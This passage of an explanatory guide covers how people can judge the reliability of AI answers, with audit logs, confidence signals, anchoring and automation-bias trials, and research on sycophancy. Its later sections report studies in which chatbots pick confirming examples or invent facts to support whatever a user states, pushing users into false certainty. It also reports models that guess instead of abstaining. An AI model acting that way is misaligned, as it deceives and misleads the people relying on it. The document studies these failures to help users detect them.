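The estimate is higher than 5% because starting from Beta(1, 1) is like adding two imaginary answers, one of them wrong. That is too pessimistic for a good model on a routine task. If published scores suggest that the model gets about one in ten such questions wrong, the officer could instead start from Beta(1, 9), which counts as ten imaginary answers, one of them wrong. After the same 40 audits, the estimate is 3 in 50, or 6%. The starting point makes little difference by then, but it matters a lot early on. After five audits with no errors,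 Beta(1, 1) gives an estimate of 14% and Beta(1, 9) gives about 7%.

An error-free record is weaker evidence of reliability than it looks. If the true error rate were 5%, the chance of finding no errors in 60 answers would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%, so 60 answers without an error are only just enough to make a rate of 5% or more look unlikely. By the rule of three, the upper 95% limit on the error rate after *n* answers without an error is about 3 / *n*, so getting the limit down to 1% takes about 300 error-free answers. Few people will ever check that many, so a personal log can show that an assistant is bad or decent at a task, but can hardly show that it is safe where one mistake in several hundred would be a disaster.

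Splitting the log by type of question is often more informative than looking only at the total. If both of the officer's errors were among the 10 questions about eligibility, the estimated error rate is 3 in 12, or 25%, for those questions and 1 in 32, or about 3%, for the other 30. But anyone who looks for a pattern after seeing the errors will usually find one, so the officer should audit more eligibility answers before concluding that the assistant is bad at them. It's better to start with two or three categories, because using too many leaves few answers in each.

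None of this works when nobody yet knows whether an idea is true. The initial estimate then has to come from how often similar ideas have turned out to be right.

### When to start the log again

The counts apply to one model doing one kind of task with one set of tools. A new model can be much better or worse. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra, Artificial Analysis reported a guessing rate of 51%, down from 92% for its predecessor. The rate rose to 59% with the later GPT-6.2 Astra. Settings can matter too, and the firm lists the same model separately at different levels of reasoning effort.

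Giving an AI new tools changes the kinds of errors it makes as well as how many. An assistant that gains web search may start copying last year's deadlines from an old page instead of inventing them. A new task needs its own log even if it seems similar to an earlier one. For example, finding a budget limit in a document has little in common with judging whether a budget is realistic.

The old counts can still serve as a starting point if they are given less weight. The officer might count the 40 old answers as ten, so that the 2 errors become half an error and the starting distribution is Beta(0.5, 9.5). Ten is a matter of judgement, and a complete change of model might justify a smaller number. If the new model then makes 3 errors in 20 answers, the estimated error rate is 3.5 in 30, or about 12%. An officer who has kept the old questions and their correct answers can test the new model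 on all of them in one sitting.

### Confidence stated in the answer

A log gives the average accuracy for a type of question. To tell which particular answers are wrong, people look for signs in the answers themselves, and the most direct sign is the model's stated confidence. Most chatbots will give a percentage if asked. But a model generates "90% sure" the same way it generates the rest of its text, so nine in ten such answers won't necessarily be right.

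Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Preview)* (2025) reports that the leading models of early 2025 were systematically overconfident on the exam. It was a particularly hard test of calibration because the models got most of the questions wrong, so nearly any confident answer was bound to be too confident. Those models are also almost two years old, so the result is a reason for caution about the confidence figures today's models give, but a poor guide to how far off those figures are.

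*Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) found that an AI's stated confidence can do harm as well as good. In the study, 184 participants answered 20 fairly hard logic puzzles, each with five options. After each answer, they saw advice from a simulated AI, described as highly, moderately or slightly confident, and could then change their answer. The researchers scripted the advice to be right on 10 puzzles. On eight puzzles, the stated confidence was high when the advice was right and low when it was wrong. On seven, this was reversed, and on the other five, the confidence was moderate.

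When the confidence matched how accurate the advice was, seeing the advice raised people's accuracy by 20 percentage points (95% confidence interval, 18 to 23). When the confidence was reversed, people's accuracy rose by 2 points, which could be due to chance.

The misleading confidence labels increased both over-reliance and under-reliance, with a larger effect on under-reliance. Fregosi and colleagues measured under-reliance among people who had first answered wrongly and then saw correct advice, using an odds ratio in which 1 means that people rejected and accepted the advice equally often. The ratio was 0.54 when the labels matched the advice's accuracy and 6.29 when they were misleading, so people rejected most of the correct advice that was labelled low-confidence. A similar ratio for over-reliance, among people who had first answered correctly and then saw wrong advice, rose from 0.14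 to 0.46. These people still tended to keep their correct answers, even when the wrong advice was labelled high-confidence.

Every participant saw the same puzzles with the same labels, so the puzzles may explain some of the difference. A real model's confidence is also unlikely to be so completely backwards. It may instead be too high on everything, a case this experiment did not test.

The user can test whether a particular model's stated confidence is informative by recording it in the audit log. Suppose the log contains 30 answers given at 90% confidence and 20 given at 60%. If 24 of the first group and 8 of the second were right (80% and 40%), the model is overconfident, but its 90% answers are still more reliable than its 60% answers, so the user can rely on the ranking but not the exact percentages. If 24 and 16 were right (80% in both groups), the stated confidence doesn't help the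 user decide which answers to check.

### Hedging, length and tone

The same comparison applies to any other sign, which is useful only if it appears at different rates in right and wrong answers. A standard warning that the assistant can make mistakes can't help you tell them apart if it appears under every answer. A hedge on a specific point, such as "I am not sure this deadline is current", at least gives you something to check.

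The lack of an "I don't know" is weak evidence that an answer is right if the model guesses freely, and stronger evidence if the model often holds back. Gemini 4 Carbon often declined to answer or gave only a partial answer. Of its answers that were clearly right or wrong, about 7% were wrong. The figure was 21% for Opus 5.5, which held back less.

Length is at best a neutral sign of reliability. A longer answer usually makes more claims, any of which could be wrong, so it needs more checking than a short one, even if it feels better supported. Tone is a worse sign, because models learn to write like confident experts whether or not what they write is correct.

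### Displayed reasoning

Many assistants show their reasoning or will explain an answer on request. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) calls an explanation plausible if people find it coherent and easy to understand, faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer, and useful if it helps people achieve their goal, such as making a better decision. Sun warns that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may give people unjustified confidence or hide how the model failed.

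Readers can judge whether an explanation is plausible, but they have almost no way to judge whether it is faithful to how the AI produced its answer. Explanations can also make people trust an AI too little. Fregosi and colleagues cite earlier research in which incoherent or irrelevant explanations made people disregard correct advice.

A reader doesn't always need to know how the model reached its answer. If the explanation for a budget limit includes a sum or quotes a clause, the grants officer can redo the sum or look for the clause. If every step of an argument holds up when checked, the argument supports its conclusion even if the model reached that conclusion in some other way. Finding that an explanation makes sense is a much weaker test than checking its steps.

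### Asking the same question again

AI software usually picks each word partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. It takes little effort to ask the question several times, each time in a new conversation so that earlier replies don't affect later ones. If two answers conflict, at least one is wrong, but agreement is harder to interpret.

*EarthRecord* (2026) reports how 12 models answered 226 questions about satellite images, with each model answering every question three times. Claude Opus 5.5 was right all three times on 193 questions, wrong all three times on 20, and sometimes right and sometimes wrong on 13. A user who treated disagreement among the three answers as a warning would have caught those 13.

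The main problem is the 20 questions that Opus got wrong all three times. If its wrong answers to a question differed, the disagreement would have warned the user there too. If they matched on all 20 questions, 20 of the 213 unanimous answers would be wrong, or about 9%. Opus was wrong in about 11% of single runs, so in the worst case three matching answers are only slightly more reliable than one.

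Weaker models gave mixed results more often, which makes their unreliability easier to notice. GPT-6 Luna had mixed results on 100 of the 226 questions. The six leading models had mixed results on 13.7% of questions that involved mapping, but on only 4.6% of those they could answer by computing from recorded data.

Asking a model the same question several times should work best for catching pure guesses. A model with no information about a stranger's birthday may well give a different date each time, but one that has learned a common misconception will probably repeat it. A different model may not share the misconception, which is one reason to ask a second model.

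## Forming your own view before and while reading the AI's answer

The person asking can give an independent opinion, just as a second model can. Their own answer is useful even if the AI is usually better at the task, as long as they decide on it before seeing the AI's.

Suppose someone gets 70% of a set of yes-or-no questions right, the AI gets 90% right, and their mistakes are unrelated. Out of 100 questions, they will agree on 66, and 63 of those shared answers (95%) will be right. They will disagree on 34, and the AI will be right on 27 of those (79%). By comparing answers, the person can separate a large group of AI answers that need little checking from a small group that need more. Someone who reads the AI's answer first and goes along with it can't separate them this way, because they agree with nearly everything.

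Writing down a confidence level as well helps to settle disagreements. If the person is right with probability *p* and the AI with probability *a*, the chance that the AI is right when they disagree is *a*(1 − *p*) / [*a*(1 − *p*) + *p*(1 − *a*)]. With *p* = 0.7 and *a* = 0.9, that is the 79% above. On a question where the person was 95% sure, the AI's chance of being right falls to 32%, so the person should probably keep their own answer even though the AI is better overall. This only works if their 95% is well calibrated and their mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. If the person and the AI share a misconception, they will agree and both be wrong.

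### Anchoring

Anchoring is the pull of a number or answer on the judgement of someone who has just seen it. *Bias by Necessity* (2026) tested whether its effect depends on when people see the anchor. Participants read background information and then estimated a quantity. They saw an anchor, a possible value for that quantity, either before or after the background. The score for each estimate was its distance from the anchor divided by the distance between the anchor and the true value, so 0 means the person stayed at the anchor. The average was 0.51 when the anchor came first and 0.68 when the background came first. With an anchor of 100 and a true value of 200, those scores correspond to estimates of about 151 and 168.

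An AI's answer may be a stronger anchor than a number alone, because it also suggests what to look for. A tenant who marks the worrying clauses in a lease before reading a chatbot's list can notice if the list leaves one out.

People can still abandon a correct answer after committing to it. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with an AI's estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments, they changed their estimate to the AI's side of a 25% threshold that mattered for the result. These changes corrected a mistake in 29 cases and replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one in 38. Those 38 are only 7% of all assessments, but in many of the 560 the AI gave the experts no reason to cross the threshold. Time pressure did not make these harmful reversals more common, although it made the experts' estimates less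 accurate.

### Asking first, answering first or working apart

A 2026 trial by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gives less support than one might expect to the obvious advice to answer first and ask the AI second. Seventy American clinicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Of these, 27 saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. The other 43 first wrote their answers using conventional resources, then pasted them into the system along with the case, and finally revised or kept them. The system also compared the clinician's reasoning with its own and pointed out the differences.

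Clinicians scored 75% without AI, 82% when they consulted it after forming their own view, and 85% when they consulted it first. The 3-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance (95% confidence interval, −1.7 to 7.6). But on the final diagnosis and the next steps, the decisions that matter most to a patient, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16).

This makes sense because the AI was better at these cases than the clinicians, averaging about 87% alone. An anchor close to the truth improves an estimate. The trial had no planted errors, so it can't show how much more the AI-first group would have suffered from bad advice. Everett and colleagues also call the trial exploratory.

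The trial found that the AI also anchored on the clinicians' answers. In a sample of 58 cases, it listed all three of the clinician's diagnoses 3% of the time when it worked from the case alone and 48% of the time when the clinician had pasted them in, even though it had been instructed to disregard them. The clinicians who answered first therefore got a second opinion that partly repeated their own, which may be one reason they did slightly worse.

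That suggests a third way of working, in which the person writes an answer, asks the AI without revealing it, and then compares the two. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) used roughly this arrangement in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 dermatology questions, then saw the answer and sources from CORA, an AI system that searches medical literature, and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

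Every physician answered first, so the study can't show that this order caused the good result. In 219 decisions, only one of the two, the physician or CORA, was right at the start. CORA was right in 171 of these (78%), and the physicians switched to the right answer in 110 of those 171 but not in the other 61. Copying CORA every time would have given about 87.5% accuracy, 5 percentage points more than the physicians achieved.

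Answering first mainly helps people see what to check. It doesn't tell them which answer to choose, and someone who treats their own answer as the default will reject a lot of good advice from a strong AI. Asking the AI first can be reasonable when a log of checked answers shows that it is much better than the user and a mistake would do little harm. Working separately is better when errors would do serious harm or when the user knows things about the case that the AI does not.

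### Making yourself stop and think

Paying people for accuracy and giving them feedback makes them more careful, but most people doing desk work get neither, so researchers have tried designing tasks that prompt people to take more care.

A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts a quick judgement and makes the person reason. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, where examples include checklists and a rule that a doctor must name an alternative before accepting a diagnosis. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos applied it to AI advice in their 2021 paper *To trust or to think*, in which people made decisions about nutrition. The forcing functions reduced over-reliance more than ordinary explanations did, and the stricter ones improved decisions but were less pleasant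 to use.

Later results are less consistent. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study in which 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. None of the three forcing functions tested reduced the bias from AI recommendations, and they did worst with people who don't much enjoy thinking hard.

In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) gave people 30 problems in a row, either science questions for the general public or short diagnostic cases for doctors. For each problem, participants gave an answer, saw a simulated AI's answer and confidence, and made a final decision. They then learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. When the doctors disagreed with the AI, they accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses if their trust was high and 8% otherwise. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses if their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

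The researchers then adjusted the AI's explanations to counter low or high trust. When a user's trust was 4 or lower, the AI gave reasons for its answer. When trust was above 8, it gave one or two reasons why its answer might be wrong. "Inappropriate reliance" here is the rate of accepting wrong advice plus the rate of rejecting right advice.

| User's trust | What the AI added | Reduction in inappropriate reliance | Improvement in accuracy |
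|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or lower | Reasons for its answer | 9–38% | 10–19% |
| Above 8 | Reasons against its answer | 19–36% | 8–20% |

The ranges span the different tasks and apply only to moments of low or high trust. Showing the explanations every time worked less well. Doctors who always saw the AI's supporting reasons made worse decisions than doctors who saw none.

A 10-second pause after the answer appeared also reduced over-reliance on the science questions when trust was high. A 10-second message before the answer, stating that the AI was thinking, did not help people with low trust, perhaps because they had nothing to think about yet.

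The groups were small, with 20 doctors in each, and participants got feedback after every problem, which is rare in normal use. Srinivasan and Thomason also could not reliably infer people's trust from their behaviour, so software that adapts automatically may not be available soon. But users can do much the same themselves. They can ask for the best reasons an answer might be wrong when it seems obviously right, and read the case for an answer before dismissing it.

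### An accuracy reminder and a traffic light

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, posted in June 2026, tested a simpler aid with 72 physicians trained in AI. Each physician judged six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained serious planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw a reminder of how accurate ChatGPT is on standard medical tests and a coloured signal for each case.

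Under the trial's registered design, three different models rated their confidence in the recommendation. The light was red if their average confidence was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was above that accuracy but below 100%, and green if it was 100%.

The physicians with the reminder and signals scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval, 1.4 to 13.9). That figure is an average over all six cases, so it doesn't separate the effect on wrong advice from the effect on right advice. If the whole gain came from the three cases with planted errors, it was about 15 points on those. If the signals also led physicians to reject good advice and lowered their scores on the other three by, say, 5 points, the gain on the flawed cases would have to be about 20. A hospital would want to know which of these happened. Misleading confidence labels can greatly reduce the use of good advice,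 as Fregosi and colleagues found with their logic puzzles.

It is also unclear whether the physicians became more vigilant. The light gave them new evidence, because three models had in effect reviewed the recommendation. The physicians got the reminder and the light together, so the trial can't show whether the reminder alone would have worked.

### What careful readers do

In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recorded the clicks, scrolling, typing and pasting of 77 people as they worked with a chatbot. The tasks were to rank 15 items for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarise a 700-word science article, and plan a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers planted believable errors in the chatbot's answers, 11 in the article task and 20 in the travel task, and measured over-reliance by how much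 those errors affected what people handed in.

People who kept few of the errors tended to spend the first seconds reading the task. One said, "I had a rough outline in my mind". On the trip task, they pasted from the chatbot one to three times a minute and sometimes edited the text. Those who kept many errors pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, and changed little.

The ranking task shows that people can consult the AI early and still think for themselves. Careful participants read the chatbot's response, then finished the ranking themselves. One asked what conditions on the moon were like and how each item might be useful, and worked out the order from that. Heavy relyers went back to the chatbot for each item or asked it for the finished list. Doubt is of little use if it only leads a person to ask the same chatbot again. Some heavy relyers hesitated for a while before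 writing to the chatbot, then accepted its answer anyway.

These are correlations, and some come from very few people (the hesitation pattern comes from nine). People who know more about a subject may both edit more and catch more errors, in which case editing more would not help a novice much. Still, people can easily notice the warning signs in their own work. For example, someone who has pasted three paragraphs without changing a word probably hasn't checked them.

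### Explanations, warnings and training

Asking the AI to justify its answer often makes matters worse. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when they saw sources or when the explanation contained visible contradictions.

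An explanation helps when it makes the answer easier to check. In five maze-solving studies with 731 participants, summarised in *AI Watchdog*, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the maze. Anyone can see whether a line drawn through a maze crosses a wall, but a fluent explanation of why a diagnosis fits leaves the reader with almost as much work as making the diagnosis.

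An AI's citations can mislead too. Chanda and colleagues asked their physicians to rate whether each citation supported CORA's answer, regardless of whether they thought the answer was correct. Citations were a useful sign of accuracy: CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where most raters saw at least one supporting citation, and on 65.8% of the others. But the physicians gave them too much weight. When a physician had the right answer and CORA gave a wrong one, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if no citation seemed to support CORA, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did.

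The physicians also made the opposite mistake, rejecting CORA's answer in 33 of the 50 cases where they were wrong, CORA was right and no citation seemed supportive. Yet among the disagreements without a supportive citation where one of the two was right, CORA was right two times in three. These groups are small, and a physician who finds an answer convincing may also judge its sources more favorably. Users can check whether the cited passage would still support the AI's answer if their own answer were correct.

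General warnings have little effect. In a trial by Kıyak and colleagues, also in the review, the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students responded to its diagnostic advice. In another experiment, discrediting AI as a source lowered people's general trust in it but did not reduce the influence of particular false claims. Describing where a system tends to fail worked better in three kinds of task, presumably because people then knew which answers to check.

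Training alone does not seem to be enough either. In the first physician trial in Pakistan, planted errors still lowered scores after 20 hours of training.

### What the extra effort costs

Forming your own view first takes time. In Everett and colleagues' trial, clinicians who answered before consulting the AI spent an average of 688 seconds on a case, compared with 631 for those who consulted it first. That difference could be due to chance, but it grew to 92 seconds when the researchers excluded six people who had not followed the instructions. An extra minute and a half is a short time for a difficult diagnosis but too long for choosing a synonym.

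Many people also dislike being slowed down. In *Drag or Traction* (2026), designers worked with AI output that was deliberately unfinished. Some found this "liberating" and others found it only a nuisance. People soon drop habits they resent, so it makes sense to save this one for questions where a wrong answer would matter.

The most serious drawback is that people may reject good advice. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment by Bo and colleagues in which 400 people solved law-school logic problems and estimated numbers from pictures. A disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that implied an answer without stating it each reduced over-reliance in at least some settings. But they generally didn't make people better at telling good advice from bad, and some participants became more confident after making poor decisions about whether to rely on the advice. If a pause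 only makes people reject advice more often, they will follow less bad advice but also miss more good advice.

To avoid this, the user can respond to a disagreement by checking both answers instead of rejecting the AI's. They find the exact point where the two differ and check which is right. If they can't tell, the AI's track record and the confidence they wrote down for their own answer are better guides than pride in having thought of it first.

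### A worked session

A volunteer is organising a 10-kilometre charity run for 300 people and needs to order drinking water. Before opening a chatbot, she writes down her own estimate. There will be two water stations, and each runner will take a 200-millilitre cup at each, which makes 120 litres. She adds 30 litres for spills, gets 150 litres, and notes that she is 60% confident.

She then describes the race to the chatbot and asks how much water to order, without mentioning her figure. It recommends 300 litres. She asks for its calculation and compares it with her own.

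| | Her estimate | Chatbot's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Two water stations | 120 litres | 120 litres |
| Spare | 30 litres | 30 litres |
| Finish line, half a litre each | none | 150 litres |
| Total | 150 litres | 300 litres |

She and the chatbot disagree only about the finish line, which she had forgotten. The chatbot is right to include it, but it has assumed that nobody else will provide water there, which it can't know. She learns from the park's booking email that the drinking fountains are switched off for repairs that month, so she orders 300 litres.

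If the email had said the park would supply free water at the finish, she would have kept to 150 litres. If she had asked the chatbot first, 300 litres would probably have looked sensible, and she would have had no reason to open the email. If she had typed in her own sum and asked whether it was right, the chatbot might well have checked the multiplication and said it was right, and 300 people would have been thirsty at the finish.

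## Why an exciting idea from an AI feels true

The volunteer organising the charity run could settle her disagreement with the chatbot by reading an email, but a new idea often can't be checked by looking something up. The physiotherapist whose chatbot suggested that bad sleepers heal more slowly, for example, has little to go on except how convincing the idea feels. It feels convincing partly because the physiotherapist takes sudden understanding and easy reading as signs of truth, and partly because the chatbot tends to supply evidence that fits what the user has already said.

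### The feeling of insight

An insight, or "aha moment", is the pleasure and certainty people feel when they suddenly understand something. Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues (2020), in *The dark side of Eureka*, tested whether that feeling can make an unrelated statement seem truer. Their 300 participants read statements with one scrambled word, such as "The Cocos Islands are part of idnionsea". They had 20 seconds to unscramble each word, saw the answer if they failed, and rated how true the whole statement was (Warren, 2019, *Eureka moments have a "dark side"*). Half of the 26 statements were false, including the one about the Cocos Islands, which belong to Australia.

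People rated a statement as truer when they had unscrambled a word in it, whether or not the statement was true, and truer still when solving the word brought an aha moment. But solving the word gave them no evidence for the statement, just as a person who unscrambles "Indonesia" learns nothing about who governs the islands.

The same thing happened with beliefs that nobody can easily prove, such as "Free will is a powerful oinliusl" (illusion). In *Irrelevant insights make worldviews ring true*, Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues (2022) recruited two samples of 1,500 people and analysed the answers of 2,489. On a scale from 1 to 12, people who worked on anagrams rated the claims 6.62 on average in the first sample and 6.81 in the second, compared with 5.75 and 6.22 for people who read the same claims without anagrams. The researchers had to exclude far more people from the anagram groups,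 which could explain part of the gap, so they ran another experiment with groups of similar size.

In that experiment, people who solved the anagram while reading the claim gave it an average rating of 6.94. People who solved the anagram and then waited ten seconds before seeing the claim gave it 5.98, almost the same as people who rated the claims before solving anything. This suggests that an aha moment makes whatever a person is considering at the time seem more credible. The experiment didn't test whether a ten-second pause reduces excitement about a claim someone has already read.

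An effect of about one point in twelve won't turn disbelief into conviction. But these insights were unrelated to the claims, and an insight about the idea itself might be more persuasive.

### Insight is usually a good sign

People have some reason to trust the feeling. In *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Multiply-Constrained Problem Solving*, people solved puzzles such as finding a word that pairs with each of three others. Answers that came suddenly were right 63.4% of the time, compared with 37.6% for answers worked out step by step. On a harder type of puzzle, the figures were 38.1% and 18.9%, so sudden answers were still more accurate, but most of them were wrong.

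Even if an aha moment also tripled the odds that an AI's idea was right, the idea's final probability would depend on how likely it was to begin with. A 50% chance of being right would rise to 75%, while a 2% chance would rise only to about 6%.

The true factor is probably smaller than three for such ideas. *Normative Data for 84 UK English Rebus Puzzles* summarises research showing that people working step by step sometimes submit a half-finished guess when time runs out, which makes sudden answers look better by comparison. Also, someone solving a word puzzle can see at once whether the answer pairs with all three words, but the physiotherapist can't see whether bad sleepers heal slowly.

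Much of the thinking behind a chatbot's idea also took place outside the reader's head. Wiley and Miller (2026), in *Aha! Ratings as Metacognitive Judgments*, note that people report aha moments even when they fail to solve a problem and someone shows them the answer. In their study, 377 students tried four puzzles, and the aha ratings were highest for solutions that began with a correct first move. Wiley and Miller conclude that the aha feeling is closely tied to getting the answer right, but that people infer the feeling from several cues, including how easily the answer came and how pleased they are to have it. A well-written explanation can make an answer come easily and please the reader.

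False insights tend to feel different from correct ones. *What about False Insights?* found that correct solutions brought more pleasure and certainty, while wrong ones were more associated with surprise. But the difference is one of degree, and people can't easily use it to tell which of their own ideas are right. Laukkonen and colleagues recall that when the mathematician John Nash was asked why he believed aliens were recruiting him to save the world, he answered that those ideas had come to him the same way as his mathematical ones.

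### Easy reading and repetition

Psychologists call the ease of taking in information "fluency". *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* explains that people tend to judge a claim truer when it is easy to read, imagine or remember. This is partly sensible, since a coherent argument is easier to follow than a muddled one. But a claim also seems truer when it is printed in a more readable colour or shown to people twice.

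People tend to rate a statement as truer when they have seen it before. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After correcting for the tendency of small studies to report larger effects, it estimated that repetition raises truth ratings by 0.37 standard deviations. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the average repeated statement seems truer than about 64% of new ones. Earlier studies found the effect even in people who knew the relevant facts or were paid for accuracy, though it was less reliable for extremely implausible claims. The effect seems to weaken when people judge whether a statement is true the first time they read it.

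A chatbot often begins its reply by restating the user's idea in better prose, so a long conversation can repeat the idea and make it easier to read. The repetition studies mostly used trivia and headlines, and people may react differently to an idea of their own. The evidence on polish is more direct. In *Lost Before Translation (2026)*, researchers passed scientific texts repeatedly from one AI to another. Readers found the final versions more credible than the originals, even when the original had been cautiously worded. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know (2024)* found that longer explanations made people more confident in an AI's answers but no better at telling which were right. The 81 participants in *Beyond "Made with AI" (2026)* could not distinguish fluent hallucinations from true text without an additional signal.

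Readers are not always so easily misled. *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* found that people rated accurate health information as more credible than misinformation in every format, and that presenting information as a chatbot's answer did not make it more credible overall. Those readers probably knew enough about health to have something to compare the information with. People have less to compare a new idea with, so the quality of the writing may influence them more.

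### How agreeable examples raise confidence

Sycophancy can mislead people even without flattery or false statements. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, treat it as a sampling problem. When users describe an idea and ask for examples, a sycophantic chatbot picks examples that would be typical if the idea were true. Users who think these examples are a fair sample will become more confident in the idea, however carefully they reason.

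Suppose the physiotherapist is choosing between two ideas. If the sleep idea is right, 80% of patients who heal slowly slept badly in the first week. Under the rival idea, sleep is irrelevant, so the share is 40%, the same as among other patients. The physiotherapist starts out 60% confident in the sleep idea, which is wrong, and asks a chatbot for reports of patients who healed slowly.

If the chatbot picks reports to fit the sleep idea, eight of the first ten patients will typically be bad sleepers. A patient is twice as likely to be a bad sleeper if the sleep idea is true (80%) than if the rival idea is true (40%), so each bad sleeper doubles the odds of the sleep idea. A patient is three times as likely to be a good sleeper if the rival idea is true (60% against 20%), so each good sleeper divides those odds by three. The odds start at 1.5 to 1 and end at 1.5 × 2⁸ / 3² = 42.7 to 1, which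 makes the physiotherapist about 98% confident. Ten reports picked at random would typically include four bad sleepers and six good ones, and would lower the physiotherapist's confidence from 60% to about 3%.

All ten of the agreeable reports could describe real patients and still give no evidence about whether sleep matters. An example with 100 physiotherapists who start from the same evidence shows why. The derivation assumes that people state each idea in proportion to how strongly they believe it, so 60 state the sleep idea and 40 state the rival. Each then gets one report chosen to fit the idea they stated.

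| | Report of a bad sleeper | Report of a good sleeper |
|---|---|---|
| 60 who stated the sleep idea | 48 | 12 |
| 40 who stated the rival idea | 16 | 24 |
| Total | 64 | 36 |
| Confidence in the sleep idea afterwards | 75% | 33% |

The average confidence in the sleep idea afterwards is 0.64 × 75% + 0.36 × 33% = 60%, the same as before. Nothing in the table depends on which idea is true, so the group can't have learned anything. But average confidence among the 60 who stated the sleep idea has risen to about 67%, and the 40 who stated the rival idea have become more confident in the rival. If the reports had been chosen at random, 40 of the 100 people would have read about a bad sleeper and 60 about a good one, and the group's average confidence in the sleep idea would have fallen to 50%, towards the truth.

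The general proof works the same way. After someone sees an example *d*, Bayes' rule changes their belief in an idea *h* from *p*(*h*) to *p*(*d*|*h*) × *p*(*h*) / *p*(*d*), where *p*(*d*) is the overall chance of that example, the sum of *p*(*d*|*h*) × *p*(*h*) over every idea. If people state ideas in proportion to their beliefs and the chatbot picks examples to fit, example *d* also turns up with probability *p*(*d*). The average new belief therefore weights each new belief by *p*(*d*), which cancels the *p*(*d*) in the denominator and leaves *p*(*d*|*h*) × *p*(*h*). Adding that up over all possible examples gives *p*(*h*), the original belief.

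### The number-rule experiment

Batista and Griffiths then tested the prediction with a version of a classic puzzle. They told 557 people that a hidden rule determined sets of three numbers and showed them 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but many people first think of something narrower, such as numbers that go up by two. In each of three rounds, participants saw a set of numbers, guessed the rule, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely their guess was to be right. A chatbot running OpenAI's GPT-5.1 supplied the second and third sets.

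The researchers gave the chatbot different instructions for different groups. If someone guessed "goes up by two", a confirming chatbot might show 8-10-12 and a disconfirming one 2-8-14, both of which fit the true rule.

| How the chatbot behaved | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Showed random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| Showed sets that broke the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
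| Showed sets that fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| Default, with no instructions on choosing sets | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

In a fifth group, the chatbot had instructions to praise people's thinking but none on which numbers to show, and 11.8% of people found the rule. People using the default chatbot, which had no instructions to flatter, did no better. The default chatbot had about the same effect on discovery and confidence as the one instructed to confirm people's guesses.

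The comparison between random numbers and the default chatbot was exploratory rather than planned in advance. The random group also lost the most participants, with 16.1% giving no final rating. But even if everyone who left had failed to find the rule, about a quarter of the whole group would have found it, roughly four times the default rate. Random numbers were better at showing people that their first guess was wrong than at leading them to the correct rule, which about 70% of those who finished never found.

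Examples that fit the guess are especially misleading in this puzzle because "goes up by two, all even" is narrower than the true rule. Every example that fits the guess also fits the rule, so none of them can expose the mistake. If the guess had been too broad, such as "any three numbers", some examples that fit it would have broken the rule and shown that the guess was wrong. An idea from a chatbot can be too narrow or too broad.

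### What happens over a hundred rounds

In a real conversation, a person's messages depend on the earlier replies. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated 100-round conversations to see what this feedback does. The simulated user wants to know which of two opposite claims is true, such as whether vaccines are safe or dangerous, and starts 50% confident in each. Every round has four steps.

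1. The user states one of the claims, choosing each with a probability equal to her current belief in it.
2. The bot privately receives two facts. Each has a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth and a 40% chance of pointing away from it.
3. The bot reports one fact. In an impartial round it picks at random. In a sycophantic round it gives whatever best supports the claim the user has just stated, and invents it if necessary.
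4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, on the assumption that the bot is impartial.

Each report multiplies the odds of one claim by 1.5, so the user becomes 99% confident in the false claim after receiving 12 more misleading reports than correct ones (1.5¹² is about 130). Chandra and colleagues call this outcome a catastrophic spiral. With these settings, its chance is less than 1% if the bot is always impartial and 50% if it is always sycophantic, because a sycophantic bot ends up confirming whichever claim the user favoured early on.

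The researchers ran 10,000 conversations at each level of sycophancy. Even when only one round in ten was sycophantic, significantly more users spiralled than with an impartial bot. A bot that invented facts at random also made some users spiral, but fewer than the sycophantic bot at every level. A sycophantic error makes the user more likely to repeat the claim in the next round and receive more support for it, while random errors don't depend on what she thinks.

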